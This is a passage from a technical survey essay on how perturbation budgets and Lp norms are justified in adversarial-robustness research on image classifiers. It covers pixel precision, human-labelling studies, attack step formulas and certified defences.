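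The square roots of these figures give the typical change per value, which fell by a factor of between two and five. Growth with √n would suggest a factor of about six, and Tanay and Griffin's argument would suggest no fall. Real networks appear to lie between the two, though the comparison is rough because the attacks used L2 and the most robust model was not always the same one. The effect was strongest on the generator task. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues connect this with the task's reliance on weaker cues. The condition about well-separated classes is also hardest to defend for that task.

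### Three budgets in one paper

Goodfellow and colleagues use three different values of ε in their own experiments, and the precision argument fits only one of them.

The first is 0.007, for their best-known picture, in which a faint pattern changes the label that GoogLeNet gives to a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On the 0-to-1 scale this would be almost two levels. But they explain that it matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, list the conversion that one popular software library uses for Inception v3, a later network in the same family:

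v = 2i/255 − 1

Here i is the stored value, from 0 to 255, and v ranges from −1 to 1, so one level of i corresponds to about 0.0078 in v. If GoogLeNet used a similar range, a perturbation of 0.007 is slightly less than one level, as the argument requires.

The second value, 0.1, is for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues say only that their preprocessing gave the data a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation. The raw CIFAR-10 values have a standard deviation of about 60 levels. If the preprocessing only rescaled them, 0.1 would be about 12 levels, which an 8-bit file can record.

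The third value is 0.25, or about 64 levels, for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. In a footnote, Goodfellow and colleagues justify it by saying that MNIST images are "essentially binary", with each pixel standing for ink or no ink. They conclude that a classifier should handle perturbations from −0.25 to +0.25, a range 0.5 wide, and add that people can read the altered digits without difficulty.

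The first half of the footnote is still a kind of precision argument, and elsewhere the paper refers to the ε "associated with the precision of our features" when discussing models trained with 0.25. But precision now refers to the differences that matter in the picture rather than those the file can store. This version doesn't single out 0.25 either, because a "no ink" pixel at 0.4 is still closer to 0 than to 1, so the same reasoning would allow any budget below 0.5. It also suggests an easy defence of rounding every pixel to black or white before classifying the digit. Rounding would remove almost all of the perturbation, but it wouldn't help with photographs, whose in-between values carry most of the content.

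In the second half of the footnote, about human readers, Goodfellow and colleagues claim that the change preserves the correct label. This claim does not depend on precision, so they already needed a second reason in 2014, when they moved from photographs to digits. Later papers nevertheless cite the precision argument for perturbation budgets of many pixel levels.

Tanay and Griffin call the choice of L∞ on grounds of precision "reasonable but arbitrary". They note that changing one corner pixel and changing every pixel by the same amount give the same L∞ norm, although people would see the second change as larger. Goodfellow and colleagues can answer this objection when both changes are too small for the image file to store, because then neither reaches the classifier and it doesn't matter which looks larger. That answer doesn't apply to changes of 64 levels, which the file can store.

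The number 1/255 also depends on the equipment. In *DMS*, a paper on how saving images weakens attacks, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that JPEG files typically use 8 bits per colour value, PNG files use 8 or 16, and camera RAW files usually use 12 or 14. With 12 bits there are 4,095 steps, so the budget would have to be about 16 times smaller for the same scene and viewer. JPEG compression also discards detail, and it removes fine patterns more readily than broad ones. The set of changes lost in a JPEG file is therefore larger than rounding alone would suggest, and it does not have the shape of an L∞ ball.

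### Changing only the last bit

Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3 with their L∞ method and report that they could give an ImageNet photograph any label they wanted by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. They call such a change impossible to detect visually. If the precision argument extends to changes of a full level, the result is a fault in the classifier whether or not anyone can see the change.

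Their averages are a little less dramatic than this summary. Over 1,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly, the attack always succeeded, with these mean L∞ distances:

| What the attacker wants | Mean L∞ (0-to-1 scale) | In levels |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 0.004 | about 1 |
| A label picked at random | 0.006 | about 1.5 |
| The hardest of 100 sampled labels | 0.01 | about 2.5 |

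A change of one level is typical when any misclassification will do, while an attacker who wants a particular label usually needs slightly more. Flipping a value's last bit is more restrictive than moving it by one level, because a flip can only raise 100 to 101 or lower 101 to 100, whereas an L∞ budget of one level lets the attacker move either value in either direction.

Researchers still use budgets of this size. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) reports results for CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 across 15 datasets. The precision argument supports only the 1/255 budget. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a survey that asks people to spot altered images, and the survey's instructions show a picture altered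 by 1/255 to warn them how difficult this can be.

### Changes smaller than one level

Taken literally, the argument covers only perturbations that change every value by less than one level. These are hard to deliver because an ordinary image file stores only whole levels. Most attacks search over real numbers, so the attacker has to round the result before saving it, and rounding can make the attack fail.

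Carlini and Wagner dealt with this by rounding each value to the nearest level. When rounding made an attack fail, they searched for a fix by changing one pixel value at a time, and this search always succeeded. They count only attacks that still work after rounding. They add that rounding rarely matters for a fast-gradient attack with ε = 0.1, because the changes are much larger than the gap between levels.

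Bu and colleagues examined 35 published attack methods and judged that 29 were at risk of losing success when pixel values are converted to whole levels. They then ran 20 publicly available tools and compared success before and after conversion. Fourteen tools lost some of their success, and eight lost more than half. The released code for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack fell from 100% to 10%, apparently because the conversion did not include their repair step. This attack searches for the smallest change that works, so its results lie just across the boundary between two classes, and a slight shift can move them back. The fast gradient sign method lost only 0.03% of its successes on MNIST with ε = 0.3, or 76.5 levels, and none when Bu and colleagues changed ε to exactly 76 levels.

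Attackers can also round pixel values in ways that help the attack. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) treats rounding as a second optimisation problem, which in its simplest version means choosing whether to round each value up or down. Zhu and colleagues use the model's gradient to choose the direction. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that many papers measure their smallest perturbations on rounded images, but that some do not report whether they do.

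The omission matters more as the reported distances shrink. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues represent pixels as real numbers between 0 and 1. In their experiments, an undefended ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, failed on 90% of the 400 × 400 food photographs with a typical change of no more than a third of a level. On the generator task, 0.06 of a level was enough. An 8-bit file could hold a perturbation that small only if about one value in 300 moved by a level and the rest stayed the same. Saving the image would erase a change spread evenly across all values. These results are the clearest cases of what Goodfellow and colleagues called irrational, but they show how the network behaves on real-valued inputs, and an attacker would have to rework the perturbations before sending them as ordinary image files.

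## The argument that small changes keep the correct label

Pixel precision can justify a perturbation budget of about one intensity level, so researchers need another reason for larger ones. Goodfellow and colleagues had hinted at one when they noted that people could still read their altered digits. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), the write-up of a security workshop lecture, developed this hint into an argument about how to grade a classifier that doesn't depend on a real attacker or an invisible change.

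### Copying labels from nearby images

Researchers would like to know how a classifier performs on any image at all, including images unlike those in its training data. To grade its answers, they need correct labels, and for pictures of objects these come from people. Asking people to label every image that an attack produces would be slow and expensive. Goodfellow's cheaper method is to copy labels:

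1. Take a test image that already has a label.
2. Assume that every image within a distance ε of it has the same label.
3. Let an attack search those images for one that the classifier labels differently, and count that as an error.

If the assumption in step 2 holds, one human label covers an enormous number of images, and a computer can do the grading alone.

Under this argument, the perturbation budget should be as large as possible without changing the class, because a larger budget tests the classifier on more images. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that researchers want perturbations to be small so that people can't see them. He would rather test classifiers on every possible image, if he had a way to label them all, and he thinks the exercise "shouldn't be primarily about human perception". Human judgment is still the best available evidence of what a picture shows, but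 people make mistakes and fall for optical illusions, and Goodfellow would like classifiers that are harder to fool than people.

This argument depends on the assumption in step 2, which researchers can test by showing people the images. Several objections to the invisibility argument do not apply to it. A change of 77 levels to a handwritten digit is easy to see, but this is not a problem if the digit stays the same. It also does not matter that real attackers ignore the ball, since Goodfellow acknowledges this and calls the whole set-up a "toy game" for basic research.

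### Why Goodfellow prefers L∞ for digits

Goodfellow also uses this argument to choose between norms. A good norm for copying an image's label to nearby images should put images of different classes far apart and harmless variations of one image close together. He looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits from different classes under each norm, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. He then compared these distances with the distance between a 4 and a copy of it with random noise of up to 0.3 added to every pixel, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

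| Pair of images | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 and a 7 (closest in L0) | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| A 7 and a 9 (closest in L1) | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| A 4 and a 9 (closest in L2) | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| A 4 and a 9 (closest in L∞) | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| A 4 and its noisy copy | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

In L2, the noisy 4 is 4.8 away from the original, while a 4 and a 9 can be only 2.83 apart. An L2 budget large enough to include the noisy 4 would also include the 9, and a researcher who gave every image within the budget the original's label would mark the classifier wrong for calling the 9 a 9. L0 and L1 have the same problem. In L∞, the noisy 4 is 0.3 away and the nearest digit of another class is 0.76 away, so a budget between those distances includes the noisy 4 and excludes digits of other classes.

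Goodfellow prefers L∞ to L2 for MNIST because the pixels are nearly all black or white. Turning a 4 into a 9 means drawing a stroke, which changes a small number of pixels by almost the full range. An L2 constraint lets an attacker concentrate the whole perturbation on those few pixels, but an L∞ constraint stops any pixel from changing by more than ε. Goodfellow adds that L0 and L1 do better in other examples and that he mainly wants to discourage L2. He also limits the advice to images. For malware, the natural way to keep the label would be to change the code without changing what it does.

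The table has two gaps. Random noise is a weak test, because an L∞ ball of 0.3 also contains changes designed to alter the digit. And the nearest 9 in the dataset may not be the nearest image that a person would call a 9.

### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, made the same kind of measurement on whole datasets. They call a dataset r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. If two such images were closer, perturbations of size up to r could turn both into the same image, which would then receive two different labels.

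Yang and colleagues measured the smallest L∞ distance between training images of different classes in four datasets. The last two columns below convert their figures into the largest budget at which the balls around images of different classes don't overlap.

| Dataset | Usual budget, as they list it | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance | In levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 94 |
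| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 27 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 12 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of its classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 23 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 images, two of them copies of one picture with conflicting labels and the third a very noisy example. Restricted ImageNet also had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. Apart from these images, the usual budgets are well below the limit. *OCCAM* (2024), a paper on choosing cheaper classifiers, found similar gaps between the classes of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, using distances between features that networks extract from the images.

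Yang and colleagues then prove that separation makes a perfectly accurate and robust classifier possible. Their classifier assigns an image to the class with the nearest member. A real picture of a dog is at distance 0 from the dog class and at least 2r from every other class. If an attacker moves the picture by less than r, it is still less than r from the dog class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it "dog". They were replying to claims that robustness must reduce accuracy, and the proof works well for that purpose.

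This result shows only that the copied labels never contradict each other, so they could still be wrong. Many of the images between a dog photograph and a cat photograph aren't in any dataset, and people might start calling them cats long before the halfway point. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure only the images in the datasets, which are quite clean and mostly leave out dogs that look like cats.

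Separation is also a poor guide to choosing a training budget. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked when the training budget was less than a fifth of the limit that separation implies. The researchers had expected it to peak at the limit itself.

### Asking people what they see

An early study with human participants supported using L0 to measure changes to images of digits. It tested images made by the Jacobian saliency map attack, which sets a few pixels at a time to full brightness until the network outputs the class the attacker chose. The researchers recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. Participants named 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly. They still named about 90% correctly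 when the attack had changed up to 14.29% of the pixels (112 of 784), but only 71% when it had changed more. The attack needed to change only about 4% of the pixels on average, so people could nearly always read the digits it altered.

This is good evidence about that attack. It is much weaker evidence about the L0 norm in general, because the attack selects pixels for their effect on a network and isn't designed to change the digit a person reads. Someone who wanted to change the digit itself could alter the same number of pixels in quite different places.

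Sharif and colleagues tested, for three norms, whether small changes keep the correct label. They asked 399 people to sort 25 small images each into ten classes. One group saw original images, and a second saw ordinary adversarial examples, which fooled a network but were not meant to fool people. The third group saw images that were about as close to the originals but designed to mislead people as well.

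They made the third set in different ways. For L0, a member of the team edited 75 digits by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible, while a network gave feedback. For L2 and L∞, they ran an attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images and steered it towards a low score on a measure of structural similarity. For the second set, they steered it towards a high score. The participants' average accuracy was:

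| Norm and distance | Originals | Ordinary adversarial examples | Made to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, between 4% and 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is the clearest. The hand-edited digits differed from the originals in 4.48% of their pixels, slightly less than the 4.90% the ordinary attack changed, yet almost no participants gave the original label. They were confident in their answers, at 4.19 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the digits had turned into other digits. Changing about 35 pixels was enough to change the label, far fewer than the 112 that had seemed to preserve it in the earlier study.

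For the colour images, average confidence in the misleading set fell to about 3, from more than 4 for the originals, which suggests that many of these images had become hard to recognise as anything. Copying the original label to such an image is still a problem, because a classifier is hardly at fault for missing a dog that people can't see either. But it is a different problem from copying the label "dog" to an image that now looks like a cat.

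The two colour studies used large budgets. The L∞ budget of 0.1 is about 25 levels, roughly three times the 8/255 that is now usual on CIFAR-10. Sharif and colleagues took it from Goodfellow and colleagues, whose own 0.1 may have been only about 12 levels. Sharif and colleagues chose the L2 distance of 6 themselves because they found no accepted limit in the literature. It corresponds to a typical change of 28 levels per value and is more than three times the largest L2 distance that an L∞ budget of 8/255 permits. They concede that people may be impossible to fool at lower thresholds, but warn that attacks on networks may then fail as well.

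Even so, their L∞ budget is just under 0.106, the radius at which balls around CIFAR-10 images from different classes begin to overlap. Copying the original labels within that budget would therefore never give one image two different labels. Yet people gave the original label to only 36% of the misleading images.

### Digits that change class inside the ball

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) developed an attack that makes small changes to an image so that its correct label changes but the classifier's answer does not. They call the result an invariance adversarial example, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

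The researchers' program took a test digit and searched the training set for the closest image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts to line the two up. It then moved the test digit towards that image as far as the perturbation budget allowed. For L0, it kept only the groups of changed pixels that mattered most. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

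An L0 attack that changed a median of 25 pixels gave 55 of 100 digits a new label. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the human editor on 26%. At 0.4, those rates rose to 37% and 88%.

A budget of 0.4 may be so much worse than 0.3 because it lets an attacker fade an old black stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4, so the two look almost equally dark. With a budget of 0.3, the old stroke stays at 0.7 and the new one reaches only 0.3. A budget of 0.4 is also above the 0.369 at which balls around MNIST digits begin to overlap, but about a fifth to a quarter of the attacks still worked at 0.3, which is below that threshold. Goodfellow's noisy 4 was a reasonable example of the images usually found in a ball of that size, but it didn't show the worst ones.

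Researchers still use the budget of 0.3 despite these results. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark for testing how well language models can break published defences, uses 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as standard values from the literature.

Wrong labels in the ball can make a proof of robustness misleading. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that was proven to keep the model's correct answer on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On their 100 machine-made examples within that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the guarantee. It agreed with the human labellers on 63% of those examples and on 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label on images that people would now label differently.

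### CIFAR-10 at the usual budget

MNIST is an unusually simple dataset, and Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only one on which researchers had made models robust to large changes. For colour photographs, the important bound is 8/255. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) sorted CIFAR-10 perturbation bounds by their effect on the label. They treat the label as unchanged at 8/255 because the changes are imperceptible. At 16/255, some images keep their class and others begin to look like something else, and at 32/255 many change class. Their evidence is sample images, not a study with human participants.

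Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked the claim about 8/255. They had trained a model that correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The other 2,629 attacked images fooled it. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled these images and rated their confidence. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

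The people gave the original label to about 64% of these attacked images on average, while GPT-4 did so for 44%. Assuming people would have been right about the other 7,371 images, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%. Their projections for larger models and datasets also levelled off near 90%, and they conclude that no amount of computing power will produce a perfect score on this benchmark.

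They then counted the images whose original label no longer seemed fair. An image was "valid" if two of the four raters gave the original label or if one gave it with high confidence. About 7% of the test set, 727 images, was invalid. Some of these were "ambiguous", meaning that no object was clearly visible. Another 39% of the invalid images, roughly 280, were "deceptive", meaning that the model and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. With the invalid images removed, the model's accuracy rose to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

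These figures could be too high or too low. The raters were three researchers who knew what they were looking at, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that people misread some of them even when they are unaltered. Accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones, which implies that the raters got more than a tenth of the unaltered ones wrong, so perhaps a third of the errors on the attacked images had nothing to do with the perturbation. But Bartoldson and colleagues looked at only one image per ball, chosen by the attack to fool a network. An attack designed to fool people would probably find a change of class in more balls.

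*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports a similar result for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images with 100 classes. A programming mistake had let an earlier attack on the defence Fort was studying change pixels by as much as 160/255, so he wrote one that stayed within 8/255. He showed a lecture audience two of its successes, with a short list of classes to choose from. Most people called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as the model had. The images were hand-picked and the poll was informal, so the result shows that changes within 8/255 can alter the label people choose, but not how often they do.

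At a perturbation size of 8/255, most images keep their correct label, but there are enough exceptions to matter once models become good. A few hundred wrong labels hardly change the ranking of a model with 50% accuracy under attack, but they make up more than a quarter of the apparent errors of a model with 74% accuracy.

Sharif and colleagues suggest a separate budget for each image as a remedy. Addepalli and colleagues found that an image's contrast is related to whether an attack can change its class within a given budget, so contrast might help to set these budgets automatically. Without a reliable automatic method, people would have to check every image, which label copying was meant to avoid.

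### Larger photographs

It is harder to test people on ImageNet, because it has 1,000 classes, many of them obscure. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) grouped some of the classes into nine familiar ones, such as dog, bird and insect. They showed 119 participants altered photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked them to pick a category.

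Gaziv and colleagues found that random changes with an L2 norm of up to 30 did not affect what people saw, and that changes designed against an ordinary network had little effect. But when they designed the changes against an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers at a norm of 30 no longer matched the original category. They could also steer people towards a category the researchers had chosen 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Showing the pictures for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

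Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 norm, so a norm of 30 is less than a quarter of the way from one to the other. It is still a large budget, equivalent to a typical change of 20 levels per value. An L∞ budget of 4/255, which is common on ImageNet, allows an L2 norm of at most about 6, and 8/255 allows about 12. The most efficient network began to steer people's answers at a norm of about 9, which is between these limits, although an L∞ budget would also rule out some perturbations of that norm that change a few values a lot. The study is therefore strong evidence against large budgets but only a reason for caution about the usual ones.

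Earlier checks were reassuring because attacks on ordinary networks produce patterns that mean nothing to people, so the labels survive. As networks become more robust, an attack also has to change features that people use, and the same perturbation budget starts to produce real changes of class. A budget that seemed safe in 2014 could therefore be unsafe for a more robust network.

L2 has a simpler problem on photographs. The object may fill only a small part of the picture, so replacing it can change the correct label at a small L2 distance. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. L∞ makes such a replacement harder but doesn't prevent every change of class. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which a pattern with an L∞ size of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, which is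 also an ImageNet class.

### Why no single budget gets every label right

A pixel norm doesn't match human judgement, so a budget small enough to keep every label also excludes images that still belong to the class. Tramèr and colleagues define ε* as the size of the smallest change that makes people assign an image to a new class. To avoid the problem, a distance would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They prove that such a distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, since one could use it to classify any image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example.

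*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines a measure under which images with different labels are always more than 1 apart. However, the ideal version of this measure uses the true class of every possible image, and anyone with that information could label a perturbed image directly instead of copying the original image's label.

The argument is less damaging to Goodfellow than it may appear, because he asked only for the largest ball that contains no images of other classes, which need not contain every image of the class. A budget at or below ε* keeps other classes out, and the images it omits are a known limitation. The difficulty is practical. ε* differs between images, researchers can't find it without asking people, and maximising the budget pushes them towards the point where labels start to change.

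### Training on copied labels

Adversarial training uses the same labels that researchers use for grading, and it teaches a model to give every image in the ball the original label. If the ball contains a frog that now looks partly like a deer, training still teaches the model to call it a frog. When the training budget on CIFAR-10 rose from 8/255 to 16/255, four training methods lost between 5 and 16 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images, and two of them became less robust to attacks of 16/255, the size they had trained on. Addepalli and colleagues blame the conflict between label and appearance. Wrong labels may not be the only cause, since larger attacks also make training harder in other ways.

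Their own method uses the model's answer to the original image as the target for perturbations that keep the class. For perturbations that may have changed it, the target is a blend of that answer and the model's answer to a more strongly altered version of the image. Asking people which perturbations keep the class would be impractical, so they rely on how they generate each kind.

Tramèr and colleagues measured the harm directly by checking how often digit classifiers agreed with people on altered digits that people had given a new label. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed on 33% of these digits, and one trained to resist changes of that size agreed on none. Networks trained with budgets below 0.1 also did worse than the undefended one, so a budget that keeps nearly all labels correct doesn't remove the harm. A trained network seems to become insensitive to changes much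 larger than its budget.

These models can still get high scores on MNIST because its digits are centred and tidy, which lets them rely on shortcuts. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting the pixels above half intensity. This count is a poor way to recognise an 8 in general, but it is a fairly good clue within MNIST, and small changes don't disturb it. When the researchers also rotated and shifted the digits during training, the models agreed with people more often, but still less often than the undefended network did.

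Goodfellow had hoped that a method that did well in the toy game, on images near labelled examples, would also do well on images that nobody could easily label. By 2018 he was disappointed, because the best defences came from training directly on images in the norm ball and didn't work outside it.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether ImageNet models trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255 categorize images as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust models confidently disagreed, such as one labeled a lion by one model and a golden retriever by the other. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four models agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of other people matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the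 time.

The four models' average agreement with people was bound to be about 50%, because on every picture one of the two models had to match the person's choice and the other had to miss it. The result does show that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between one participant and another.

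## The argument from mathematical convenience and shared benchmarks

Some researchers say they use pixel norms partly because a computer can calculate them almost instantly, whereas finding out what people see in an altered image takes participants, time and money. Goodfellow writes that norms are "convenient to implement and to study mathematically", and he compares the norm ball to the fruit fly, which biologists study because it is easy to work with. On this view, the norm ball only has to provide a clear and difficult problem on which researchers can compare their results.

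### The best step in each norm

An attacker who is limited to a norm ball wants the perturbation that raises the classifier's loss the most. The loss of a deep network is a complicated function, but for a very small perturbation it is nearly linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ

Here g is the gradient, which lists how steeply the loss rises with each value in the image. The best small step is the δ that makes g · δ = g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ as large as possible while ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. This problem has an exact answer for each norm:

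- **L∞.** Each value can move by up to ε whatever the others do, so the best step is that of the fast gradient sign method, δ = ε · sign(g). The loss rises by ε‖g‖₁.
- **L2.** The product g · δ equals ‖g‖₂ ‖δ‖₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two. It is largest when δ points the same way as g, so δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂ and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₂.
- **L1.** Each unit of budget spent on value i raises the loss by |gᵢ|. The attacker therefore spends the whole budget on the single value with the steepest slope, and the loss rises by ε‖g‖∞.

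One formula covers every p above 1. The change to value i is proportional to sign(gᵢ) · |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)), scaled so that the whole step has norm ε. At p = 2 the exponent is 1, which gives the gradient itself. As p grows the exponent shrinks towards 0 and only the signs matter, and as p approaches 1 the exponent grows without limit and the steepest value crowds out the rest. With three values, a gradient of (4, −3, 1) and a budget of 1, the steps are:

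| Norm | Best step | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (1, −1, 1) | 8 |
| L2 | (0.78, −0.59, 0.20) | 5.10 |
| Lp with p = 1.5 | (0.79, −0.44, 0.05) | 4.51 |
| L1 | (1, 0, 0) | 4 |

The last column doesn't rank the norms, because a budget of 1 allows much more change in L∞ than in L1.

The L1 step has a practical problem because each value must stay between 0 and 1, so an attacker with an L1 budget of 20 has to change at least 20 values to use it up. Duhme and colleagues use an attack that builds this limit into the step for any p above 1. It limits each value's change to the room it has left and distributes the rest of the budget among the other values. For n values, the number of operations is roughly proportional to n log n.

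### Getting back into the ball

After several steps the perturbation may exceed the budget, as (3, −2, 0.5) does when the budget is 2. The attack then replaces it with the nearest perturbation inside the ball.

- For L∞, the attack cuts off every entry at ±2, which gives (2, −2, 0.5).
- For L2, it shrinks the whole perturbation in proportion. The norm is 3.64, so every entry shrinks by a factor of 2/3.64, which gives (1.65, −1.10, 0.27).
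- For L1, it takes the same amount λ off the size of every entry, stopping at zero, and chooses λ so that the remaining sizes add up to 2. Here λ is 1.5 and the result is (1.5, −0.5, 0).

The result must also be a valid image. Under L∞, this only adds another limit on each value, which can be enforced by clipping again. Under L1, the limit on the total change interacts with the limits on individual values, and clipping after the attack can ruin it. Shirian and colleagues tested this on 4,750 small images, combining an L1 budget with a cap of 16/255 on the change to any value. An ordinary L1 attack fooled the model on 4% of the images when its largest changes were clipped to the cap afterwards, and on 92% when it respected the cap at every step. Both versions had the same set of allowed images, so using only the first would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

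These recipes work because Lp balls with p ≥ 1 are convex, meaning that any weighted average of two allowed perturbations is also allowed. L0 lacks this property, since the average of two one-pixel changes generally changes two pixels. The set of images that people can't tell from the original is much harder to work with, because it has no formula and an attack would need a person's judgment after every step.

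Mądry and colleagues found that the search inside an L∞ ball was also easier than they had expected. They started projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, which gave them some confidence in training against this one.

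The search seems less reliable in L1. One attack that Shirian and colleagues ran on an undefended ImageNet model, with an L1 budget of 20, succeeded on 63.5% of images. When they added a cap of 32/255, it succeeded on 78.75%. A cap only removes options, so a perfect search could not do better with one. The uncapped attack must have missed many adversarial examples.

### Proofs that hold in one norm

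A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Some researchers therefore build classifiers that come with a certificate, which proves that the predicted label can't change within a given distance of the image.

Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, describe a simple way to get one. Suppose that a classifier's score for any class can change by at most K for each unit of distance that the image moves. K is called a Lipschitz constant. After a move of r, the top score may have fallen by Kr and the runner-up may have risen by Kr, so the label is safe while

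r < (top score − runner-up score) / 2K

The Lipschitz constant K limits how much a classifier's output can change per unit of distance between inputs, measured in whichever norm the researcher used to establish K. A classifier with a small K in L1 may have a large K in L2, so the researcher has to choose a norm before starting the proof.

Randomized smoothing, which in 2022 was the only kind of certification practical for ImageNet according to Levine and Feizi, shows how a norm can come out of the method. In its best-known form, a program adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so the overlap between the noisy copies of two images depends only on the straight-line distance between them. The guarantee is therefore in L2. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share q of the copies (more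 than half) get the winning label, the label holds within an L2 distance of

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.25 and q = 0.99, r is about 0.58. In practice the program has to estimate q from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

A researcher can convert this L2 guarantee into an L∞ guarantee, but the L∞ radius is much smaller. An L∞ change of ε can have an L2 norm of up to ε√n, where n is the number of input values, so an L2 radius of 0.58 covers L∞ changes of only up to about 2.7 pixel levels out of 255 on a 32 × 32 colour image, and less than half a level on a 224 × 224 one.

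Levine and Feizi certify "fractional" norms, with p between 0 and 1. They start from their earlier method for L1, which places dividers Λ apart, with a random offset, along each value's range and gives the classifier only the gap that the value falls into. If two images differ by d in one value, the chance that a divider separates them is d/Λ. Summed over all values, the chance that the classifier can tell the two images apart is at most ‖δ‖₁/Λ, so its average score can't change by more than that. With Λ = 10, the average score changes by at most 0.1 per unit of L1 distance, so if the top two classes have average scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the label holds within an L1 distance of 3.

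For a smaller p, they also vary the spacing at random, which makes the chance of separation proportional to d^p instead of d. The proof then covers any distance that sums a concave function of each value's change, meaning a function that rises steeply at first and then flattens. L2 and L∞ do not have this form. Since images have a finite number of levels, averaging exactly over every divider position is also possible and gives a guarantee that holds with certainty.

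They admit that nobody had yet carried out attacks bounded by fractional norms, and they call the defence proactive. They do suggest that it might apply to an attacker who replaces some pixels completely and slightly disturbs others. Still, the proof seems to have come before the threat. That is reasonable for mathematics, but proving robustness under a norm doesn't show that the norm was worth certifying.

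### Claims that others can refute

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) make a more general methodological argument in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences written after attackers had broken most published ones. They argue that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and that without a threat model, a claim of robustness tends to fail in one of two ways. If a defence's inventors claim robustness to any change at all, anyone can refute them by pasting a different object into the image. If they claim robustness to "small" changes without defining small, they can dismiss every successful attack as too big.

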